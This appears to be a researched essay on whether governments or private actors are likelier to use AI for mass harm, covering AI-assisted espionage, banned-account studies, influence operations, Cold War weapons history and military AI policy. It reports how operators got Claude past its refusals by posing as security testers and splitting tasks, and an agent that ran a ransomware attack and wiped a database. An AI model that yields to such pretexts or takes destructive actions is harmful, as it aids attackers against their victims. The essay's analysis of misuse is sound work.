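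Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round that training by claiming to work for security firms and to be testing defences, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. The human operators did the rest, including making the key decisions about whom to attack, when to break in and what to steal. Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

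#### The critics' case

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's report. Some called it "made up" or said the company was overstating the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value".

Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the tools the attackers used and the computers they worked from. Investigators usually publish these traces so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have hit them, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Without them, outsiders cannot confirm the campaign.

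The critics are right that Anthropic's report names the Chinese state as the sponsor without giving evidence for the link. Their criticism is less convincing as a reason to think that nothing happened, because a company inventing a story to advertise its model would be unlikely to add that the model made up results.

Anthropic's later reporting also lends some credibility to its account of GTG-1002, though it doesn't confirm who was behind the operation. The 2026 report includes indicators for many of its cases, and outsiders had already found several of the same operators or methods. In July 2026, Microsoft had described a technique that the Russian spies used to infect the devices of guests on hotel networks. Journalists at Forbidden Stories had exposed one of the surveillance vendors in 2023.

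### A year of banned accounts

Famous cases are a poor guide to what malicious users normally do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts banned, selected because they had enough detail to analyse. The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the techniques used and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

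They also gave each operator a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the operator's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The formula for expected harm given earlier multiplies its factors, so one zero makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues used addition so that someone who has built working malicious software but has not yet attacked anyone still gets a meaningful score. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

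Most of the operators used Claude to prepare. About 69% developed tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used the model to move between machines inside a network they had entered, and those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of operators rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise.

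The results on skill are the most relevant to comparing states with private actors. An operator's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an operator used was no better a guide. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk operators, but received the maximum score of 100 because it had linked them into a largely automatic operation.

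This supports Anthropic's view that skill matters less than it used to. But the study does not divide the accounts into states, criminals and individuals, and it includes only people Anthropic caught. If highly skilled operators are better at evading detection, or avoid Claude, the study understates how much skill still matters.

### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, less than a year after GTG-1002, an apparent amateur used an AI agent to run a largely automatic ransomware attack, in which attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The security firm Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer. CyberScoop reports that the agent was involved from the first survey of the victim's systems to the ransom note, but did not carry out every step. Happe and colleagues, however, call it the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model.

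Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, is more sceptical. A seemingly unskilled human still directed the agent. Nobody had stored the keys needed to unlock the data, and the victim had no bitcoin address to pay. The agent also wiped a working database and left a demand the victim could never meet, according to The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026).

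The attack failed as extortion but worked as vandalism, because destroying data doesn't require keys or a payment address. An unskilled operator may therefore have more success using AI for sabotage than for theft, though wiping one database is still very far from causing mass harm.

### Influence operations on ChatGPT

Many of OpenAI's recent cases also involve states. In February 2026, the company described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). In August, OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the operation.

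OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two larger operations that followed in October, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their own original research, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

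ChatGPT's role was fairly modest. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes to forge leaked documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories reached a wider audience when the operators placed them in established media than when they relied on fake social media accounts.

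Anthropic's cases show the same pattern. It rated eight of its nine influence operations on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories measure how far such material spreads. Only one, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily through a local radio station, reached Category 4. Most of the other material drew little or no real audience. AI has made propaganda easy to write, but an operator still needs someone to publish it, so states that control broadcasters or can afford a front organisation with real employees have an advantage over a lone operator with a thousand fake accounts.

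### What the companies cannot see

A company that runs an AI service sees what its users type but little of what happens next. People who misuse AI often combine several services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages. The Chinese dating studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and moderation, so each company saw only part of the operation.

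Banning an account also does little once an operator has another model. Mali's surveillance platform runs on locally installed models, so the ban interrupted its development but not its use. A Chinese military researcher built software with Claude and then connected it to a self-hosted model. One covert platform for virologists used more permissive competitors for requests that Claude would refuse. Happe and colleagues say that smaller models, which people can run on their own machines, are starting to achieve competitive results in hacking.

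The best-equipped and most careful operators are the most likely to be missing from records of AI misuse. A government with its own AI developers never needs to open an account with a foreign one. A cautious criminal can run an open-weight model on rented hardware, where no developer monitors its use. Many of those who were caught were careless. Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location from Anthropic's systems but named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.

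Disclosure is also selective for political and commercial reasons. Because of Anthropic's regional bans, a Chinese, Russian or Iranian official breaks its rules just by logging in, but an American agency can be a paying customer, and work within the terms of its contract would not count as misuse. None of the 37 cases involves an American government operator, but that is weak evidence about what the American government does with AI. Anthropic did trace one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which is not an American adversary.

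### How close the cases come to the three aims

Hacking, influence operations, surveillance and fraud account for 26 of Anthropic's 37 cases. Their operators wanted secrets, money, votes or less dissent at home. The surveillance cases come closest to domination, because they help governments control people over long periods. But each government was watching its own citizens, exiles or particular foreign groups, and none appeared to be planning to rule everyone.

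The other 11 cases concern weapons and biology, where mass harm is at least conceivable. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. A freelance team in Russia worked on a swarm of drones that could select a person as a target and detonate without a human decision. The Chinese military researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, with a standard scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan. These operators were preparing to fight particular enemies. Their weapons could kill many people in a war, but nothing suggests that the operators wanted to harm humanity in general.

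The five biological cases are harder to interpret. All of them involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic's safety filter blocked one request concerning a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. A military institute was to carry out the work. Such research can help develop vaccines as well as weapons.

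Scientists may not know whether their research is for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. But when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

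Nobody in these cases is known to have sought human extinction. Anthropic describes none of the 37 operators as a terrorist group or a doomsday cult. Some violent attackers elsewhere have consulted chatbots, but attacking some people is a different aim from killing everyone. The lack of known cases is some evidence that the aim is rare, but it can't rule out that a few people hold it. If one malicious user in 10,000 wanted extinction, a random sample of 832 malicious users would still include none of them about 92% of the time.

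## Would a government build a weapon that threatens everyone, itself included?

Governments have better means of causing human extinction than any other possible operator, so the case that they would not attempt it rests on their motives. Rulers generally want themselves, their families and their followers to live. They also need a population to pay taxes and fight wars. Finally, a government's enemies know where its cities and armies are, so the prospect of retaliation gives it a reason not to attack.

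Automation could weaken the second of these reasons. A ruler whose machines did most of the work and the fighting would depend less on people. But a ruler who wanted to be obeyed would still need people to rule, and automation would not weaken a ruler's wish to survive.

### What Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war

The best test of this argument is the behaviour of leaders who could have killed a large part of humanity. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises a study that an American defence contractor finished for the Pentagon in 1995, based on interviews with former Soviet officials. During an exercise in 1972, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. When officers asked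 him to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A Defence Ministry study had concluded in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first.

The Cuban leader Fidel Castro pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to take a harder line against the United States and suggested nuclear strikes. He stopped after Soviet officials told him how the fallout and other ecological effects would harm Cuba.

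Former officials have reason to present themselves as peaceful, and these interviews took place years after the events. But former American officials interviewed for the same study also thought that Soviet leaders were risk-averse and did not believe they could win a nuclear war.

The same leaders kept building missiles, partly because, according to the study, the defence industry had more influence than the generals. The industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and when some officials proposed cuts, it objected that the cuts would cause unemployment. Brezhnev was barely active after a stroke in 1976. A state can therefore acquire the means to destroy itself without any leader wanting to use them.

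American planners also accepted effects they could not confine to their targets. Their first integrated nuclear war plan, from the early 1960s, listed 1,043 points to strike in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Radiation from the strikes would have exceeded limits set by America's own military chiefs, and some officials feared for civilians in neighbouring countries.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

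A contagious disease is even harder to confine than radiation, because it goes wherever infected people go. The Soviet Union nevertheless ran a secret programme to turn diseases into weapons after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people in military laboratories and at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

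Soviet biological weapons included plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person, as well as anthrax, which rarely does. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the military command had ordered a standing stock of 20 tons of smallpox, though that figure depends heavily on his account. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it until a worldwide vaccination campaign, which the Soviet Union had proposed, eradicated the disease by 1980. Countries then stopped vaccinating, so each year more Soviet citizens had no protection against their own army's weapon.

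In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, who led the regional Communist Party at the time, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992 as president of Russia. If the facility had released smallpox instead, the outbreak might have spread beyond the city.

Alibek said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. Fear of a rival is enough to explain what they did, and nothing suggests that anyone in charge wanted to kill everyone. Deterrence explains much less, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. The Soviet programme shows that a government may build something that could kill its own people if it fears an enemy enough and expects to keep control.

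### What the United States says about present programmes

American officials have long doubted that Russia fully ended this work. In a 2005 report, the State Department named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to Arms Control Today. The biological section of the State Department's compliance report (2025) had entries for four of them: China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to the Washington Times (2025), the report warned that Russian, North Korean and Iranian research raised concerns about compliance with the treaty. The newspaper wrote that the report also said China's military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses in 2024, and was using AI in the work.

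All four governments deny having biological weapons programmes. Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the 2021 edition of the American report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia's Defence Ministry, in turn, claims that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine did military work on diseases such as plague and Ebola, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). But the presence of a pathogen in a laboratory does not prove that anyone is making a weapon. The encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the theory behind Russia's 2022 formal complaint about Ukraine as debunked.

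The treaty has no formal system for checking compliance, according to the same article. Outsiders therefore have to take the American findings largely on trust, and American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq's biological weapons in 2003. The Soviet case also shows that a denial is weak evidence that a state has no programme. The findings are reason to suspect that some states still want such weapons, but they don't establish how far any programme has got.

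### Kahn's doomsday machine

A government might also build a weapon that threatens everyone to deter attacks, intending never to use it. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme version in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined spending $10 billion on a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that monitored sensors all over the United States. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions in the country, it would set off the device.

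The machine is meant to make the threat of retaliation credible. Suppose a country has just suffered a nuclear attack. Retaliating would not bring back its dead and might provoke another attack, so its leaders could well decide against it. An enemy who expects that decision has less reason to hold back. If retaliation is automatic, the leaders' reluctance no longer matters. A rational government might therefore commit in advance to retaliation that it would not choose after an attack.

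A simple calculation shows how strong such a threat can be. Let *p* be the probability of retaliation, *L* the attacker's loss if it comes and *G* the attacker's gain if it does not. An attacker who weighs only these amounts will hold back if:

**p × L > (1 − p) × G**

If an attacker stands to lose 100 times what it could gain, a chance of retaliation just under 1% is enough to deter it. A machine that makes retaliation almost certain adds little deterrence against an enemy who calculates like this, though it may matter against one who believes the victim will do nothing.

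The drawback is that such a machine could go off by mistake. If the chance of that were 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one such error in 50 years would be about 5%, and with Kahn's device a single error would be enough to kill everyone.

Kahn thought nobody should build a doomsday machine. The Hudson Institute, which he helped found, lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine would not be controllable at all. He also saw that rivals would copy it. If each side programmed its machine to go off in response to a list of forbidden acts, the first act on both lists would probably be building a doomsday machine.

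He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and draw up a formal requirement for such a weapon, but he found that practically everyone rejected it. He thought most decision-makers would rather surrender or run a large risk of surprise attack than build one. Apart from morality and disgust, his main explanation was that the United States and the Soviet Union both had too much to lose. That explanation does not apply to a government that expects to lose everything anyway.

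### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, is the closest thing to Kahn's machine that anyone is known to have built. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the 1980s so that the country could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Perimeter is a set of communication links and fixed procedures, not an AI system.

*Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes how Perimeter fits into the wider command system. When early-warning equipment detects an attack, the leadership can issue a preliminary command, which allows command posts to transmit a launch order later. The command posts then wait for that order, but if they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on home territory, they can issue it themselves. Perimeter delivers the order by firing command missiles, which transmit it to the missile silos as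 they fly over the country. Any surviving missiles there launch without action by their crews.

#### How automatic is it?

Sources disagree about how much of this is automated. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. He wrote that a small team had to carry out mechanical procedures and that the rest was totally automated. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), said that the power to launch passed to a junior official in a bunker.

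The former Soviet officials in the Pentagon study contradicted one another too. One general said the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing it. Several others said it had been deployed but would be switched on only in a crisis.

Podvig cites a Soviet document showing that the system did not run automatically at the time. The proposal to automate it applied only to crises. A retired general who worked on the main bunker after 2005 says the system can now run either automatically or not, which Podvig says was already possible in the 1980s. On this evidence, Russia probably has an automatic mode but does not normally use it.

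The bunker is inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought enough steel for the bunker to
 match the amount in three Eiffel Towers. Podvig agrees there was a major upgrade but says the system was not reactivated, because it had never been switched off.

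Podvig also doubts that the last human in the chain adds much safety, since an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on is doing what a circuit could do. He is more worried about the earlier steps, when computers assess the warning data and leaders decide whether to issue the preliminary command. People have sometimes been a safeguard there. When the Soviet missile force's command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake, only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error.

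#### A doomsday machine that nobody announced

Unlike Kahn's device, Perimeter would launch missiles at an enemy rather than strike the whole world. But by the 1970s, Soviet military analysts had begun to recognise that a nuclear war could drastically affect the climate, so Soviet planners had reason to know that retaliation might kill people everywhere.

Perimeter was also secret, whereas Kahn's machine works only if the enemy knows about it. Moscow did not tell even its own arms negotiators. Thompson explains the secrecy by arguing that the system was meant partly to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who saw a possible attack on radar might have had ten minutes to decide whether to fire. With retaliation assured, that leader could wait to find out whether the signal was an attack or a flock of geese. Thompson thinks the system made the world safer overall. Blair stressed the danger of an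 accidental launch, which he thought rose in a crisis. Both could be right, since the system reduces the pressure to fire early but creates another way for a false reading to start a war.

The United States relied more on people. According to Blair, it gave military commanders authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Neither government wanted extinction, but both arranged in advance for a retaliation that could have killed a large part of humanity.

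### Deaths from government killing and from terrorism

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel, in *Death by Government* (1994), estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, mainly by adding a famine in Mao's China and deaths under colonial rule. Benjamin Valentino, another political scientist, estimated 60 million to 150 million for the century in *Final Solutions* (2004).

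The dispute is partly over what to count. Some historians count a famine that a government caused and let continue as mass killing, while others require an intention to kill. Rummel's method is also disputed because he collected high and low figures from other writers and settled on a number between them, so poor sources could inflate his totals. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, using archives opened after the Soviet collapse, estimated about 6 million deliberate killings, or 9 million including deaths the regime could have foreseen.

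The Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks by private groups and individuals, records about 410,000 deaths from 1970 to 2017. The table compares yearly averages.

| Estimate | Period | Deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government killing, Rummel's first total | 1900–1987 | 169 million | 1.9 million |
| Government killing, Rummel's revised total | 20th century | 262 million | 2.6 million |
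| Government killing, Valentino | 20th century | 60–150 million | 0.6–1.5 million |
| Terrorism | 1970–2017 | about 410,000 | about 8,500 |

Even the lowest estimate of killings by governments is about 70 times the figure for terrorism. The two figures cover different periods, and the worst decades for government killing came before 1970, but governments have also killed more people than terrorists since then. The Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia caused the deaths of between 1.5 million and 2 million people in less than four years, about four times as many as terrorists killed worldwide in 48 years.

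This is strong evidence that governments can want mass harm and carry it out. It is also evidence about domination, because many of the victims lived under the governments that killed them, and the killing helped those governments keep power or remake society. It is much weaker evidence of how terrorists, who have had far smaller means, would behave with better weapons.

These totals also cannot be extrapolated to human extinction. We can't assume that a government is a thousandth as likely to kill a billion people as it is to kill a million. Even Nazi Germany, which set out to exterminate the Jews, intended other people to live on and rule. The absence of any past attempt at extinction is not conclusive either, because nobody would be left to record a successful one.

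### A ruler who is malevolent or has nothing left to lose

Most rulers may want to survive, but a single exception could be enough for such a weapon to be built. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued that some of the worst atrocities in history happened because people with unusually cruel and manipulative personalities gained power. They focused on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits often seek power, and the article's likely examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann proposed research into ways to detect these traits and keep people who have them out of power.

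When a reader later asked about people who want to kill everyone, one of the pair replied that rulers who would make the long-term future worse were of more interest and probably much more numerous, and that Hitler, Mao and Stalin would not have wanted to destroy the world. So even the main argument for worrying about malevolent rulers is chiefly about domination and mass harm.

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2021 that large organisations such as armies, fossil fuel companies and technology companies create most of the danger, because competition and profit reward them for taking risks. The Soviet arms industry supports his argument, since it produced surplus missiles even without a sadistic leader. But institutions do not explain everything a dictator does, because Stalin's successors inherited much the same state and killed far fewer people.

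Personality is also hard to use as a warning sign. Nobody gave Stalin a psychological test, and historians who diagnose him already know what he did. Some people with the same traits never kill anyone. A government that screened candidates for office could also use the test to disqualify its opponents.

Desperation may be easier to recognise than malevolence. In October 1962, Castro expected an American invasion of Cuba and urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to respond with a nuclear strike on the United States if it happened. In March 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Hitler ordered the destruction of its transport, industry and supplies. Both were ready to accept enormous losses among the people they led, though neither was trying to kill all of humanity.

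Other people stopped them. Khrushchev rejected Castro's advice, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, worked to prevent officials from carrying out the demolition order. A ruler who could give such orders to AI agents would need fewer people to agree. A commercial model might refuse, but a government that trains its own models can try to make them comply. The self-preservation argument is therefore weakest for a ruler who expects to die or lose power soon and needs few people's cooperation to use the weapons.

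## Does rivalry among the United States, China and Russia make them likely operators?

Rivalry can lead a government to build dangerous systems even if its leaders are neither cruel nor desperate. The United States, China and Russia fear one another's AI, and all three are putting AI into their own armed forces. None has shown any sign of wanting to kill everyone. They are much more likely to operate an AI system that does mass harm to an enemy, or one that does far more harm than they intended, than one meant to kill everyone.

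### The United States

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". Hegseth heads the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), set up seven projects. One develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models.

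Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, *alignment* means how closely a system does what the people responsible for it want. Hegseth did not define the word and might have meant agreement among the department's offices, but the technical meaning is more natural in a document about AI models. On that reading, the American government has openly accepted some risk that its military AI will misbehave, because it considers delay more dangerous.

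The same memo calls for the military to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The argument for haste is that an army that waits for flawless software may lose to one that doesn't, and that commercial developers have already done some testing. But those developers have mostly tested their models for civilian work.

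Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would put the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, with a first version operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials planning it have written that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

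The main American limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each strike, and a secretary can change it because it is department policy, not law. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The Institute for National Strategic Studies notes that both chambers' drafts of the 2026 defence bill told the department to develop rules for governing AI and teams to assess its models.

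Hegseth's strategy also stops AI companies from adding their own restrictions on military use. It gave the department 180 days to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk, and Anthropic sued in March 2026, according to headlines collected in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026). The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. But few laws deal specifically with autonomous weapons, so requiring uses to be lawful rules out less than it might seem to.

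In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States military relied on AI more extensively than in any earlier war, the South China Morning Post reports. One of its main tools was the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and recommends operations. According to The Decoder, the military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying that one of them was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Maven project, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession for two decades, so some of the blame lies with people who were no longer good at checking.

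### China

China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and its armed forces have been preparing for it since. In October 2025, Reuters drew on Chinese patents, research papers and procurement records to describe plans to use models from the commercial developer DeepSeek in drone swarms, robot dogs and battle planning. Scientists at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These figures come from the university itself and don't measure the quality of the assessments.

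Private Chinese firms are also involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one of them, Jing'an, claims to have tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft within days by comparing ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications, but they worry about the trend.

In public, Chinese officials are more cautious about military AI than Hegseth is. Li Chijiang, an arms control official at the Foreign Ministry, promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at an international summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. But China, like the United States, declined to join the summit's declaration on responsible use, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

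China has also said since 2018 that it favours a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But the definition it gave the United Nations covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. If the party's leaders believe the warning, they have a selfish reason to avoid building such a system. That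 may not be enough to stop them, since Soviet leaders kept building missiles even though they knew what a nuclear war would do.

Official statements may make China look safer than it is, because its military publishes little about how it tests or approves AI weapons. The United States looks more reckless partly because documents such as Hegseth's memo are public.

### Russia

Russia has tested its military AI in its war against Ukraine, which jams radio signals. A drone that depends on a pilot is useless once it loses contact, so both countries have been building drones that can finish an attack alone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was Chinese and contained an American Nvidia module. Russia can field useful military AI despite its shortage of large data centres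 because the software in a drone can be far smaller than a frontier model. In November 2025, Russia made its drone forces a separate branch of its military.

Russian officials say that humans should stay in control of AI weapons, but they insist that each state should decide what that control consists of, and they oppose a binding treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution a year later.

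Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world is weak evidence of a plan for domination, though critics of Russia often cite it. Putin was speaking to schoolchildren, and he added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious concern. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) thought the United States, Russia and China were all likely to explore nuclear uses of AI. Russia already has Perimeter, which probably has an automatic mode. It is also testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. The extent of Poseidon's autonomy is not public.

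### What Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China reached their one relevant understanding before 2026 in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans and not AI should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. The two countries cooperated little further until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, The Standard reports.

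When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not announce any limit on AI weapons.

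On November 19, the presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent described two different rules, one requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" and another barring AI from acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks out and destroys one truck without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second.

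Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of it in any written statement released after the talks. In a vaguer account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". As far as anyone outside the talks knows, the presidents did not agree on any definitions, inspections or penalties. Without a definition, a human could count as "involved" by approving a campaign in the morning and leaving the software to choose every target that day.

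Russia took no part in any of these talks, so American and Chinese generals could argue for loosening the rule on the grounds that Russian machines will not wait for a human. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests a way around such rivalry, in which each country insists that its adversaries keep humans in control. Generals would be glad to see the enemy accept slower weapons, even if they might not accept them for their own forces for the sake of safety.

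### How a chatbot's mistake nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that AI had helped produce it (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

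*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other because of its familiar format. Commanders prepared an interception. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

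One of CNN's sources probably overstated the danger in saying the episode "almost started a war". An armed boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but crises between the two countries have ended peacefully before. In 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days before diplomats settled the matter. CNN's account also relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

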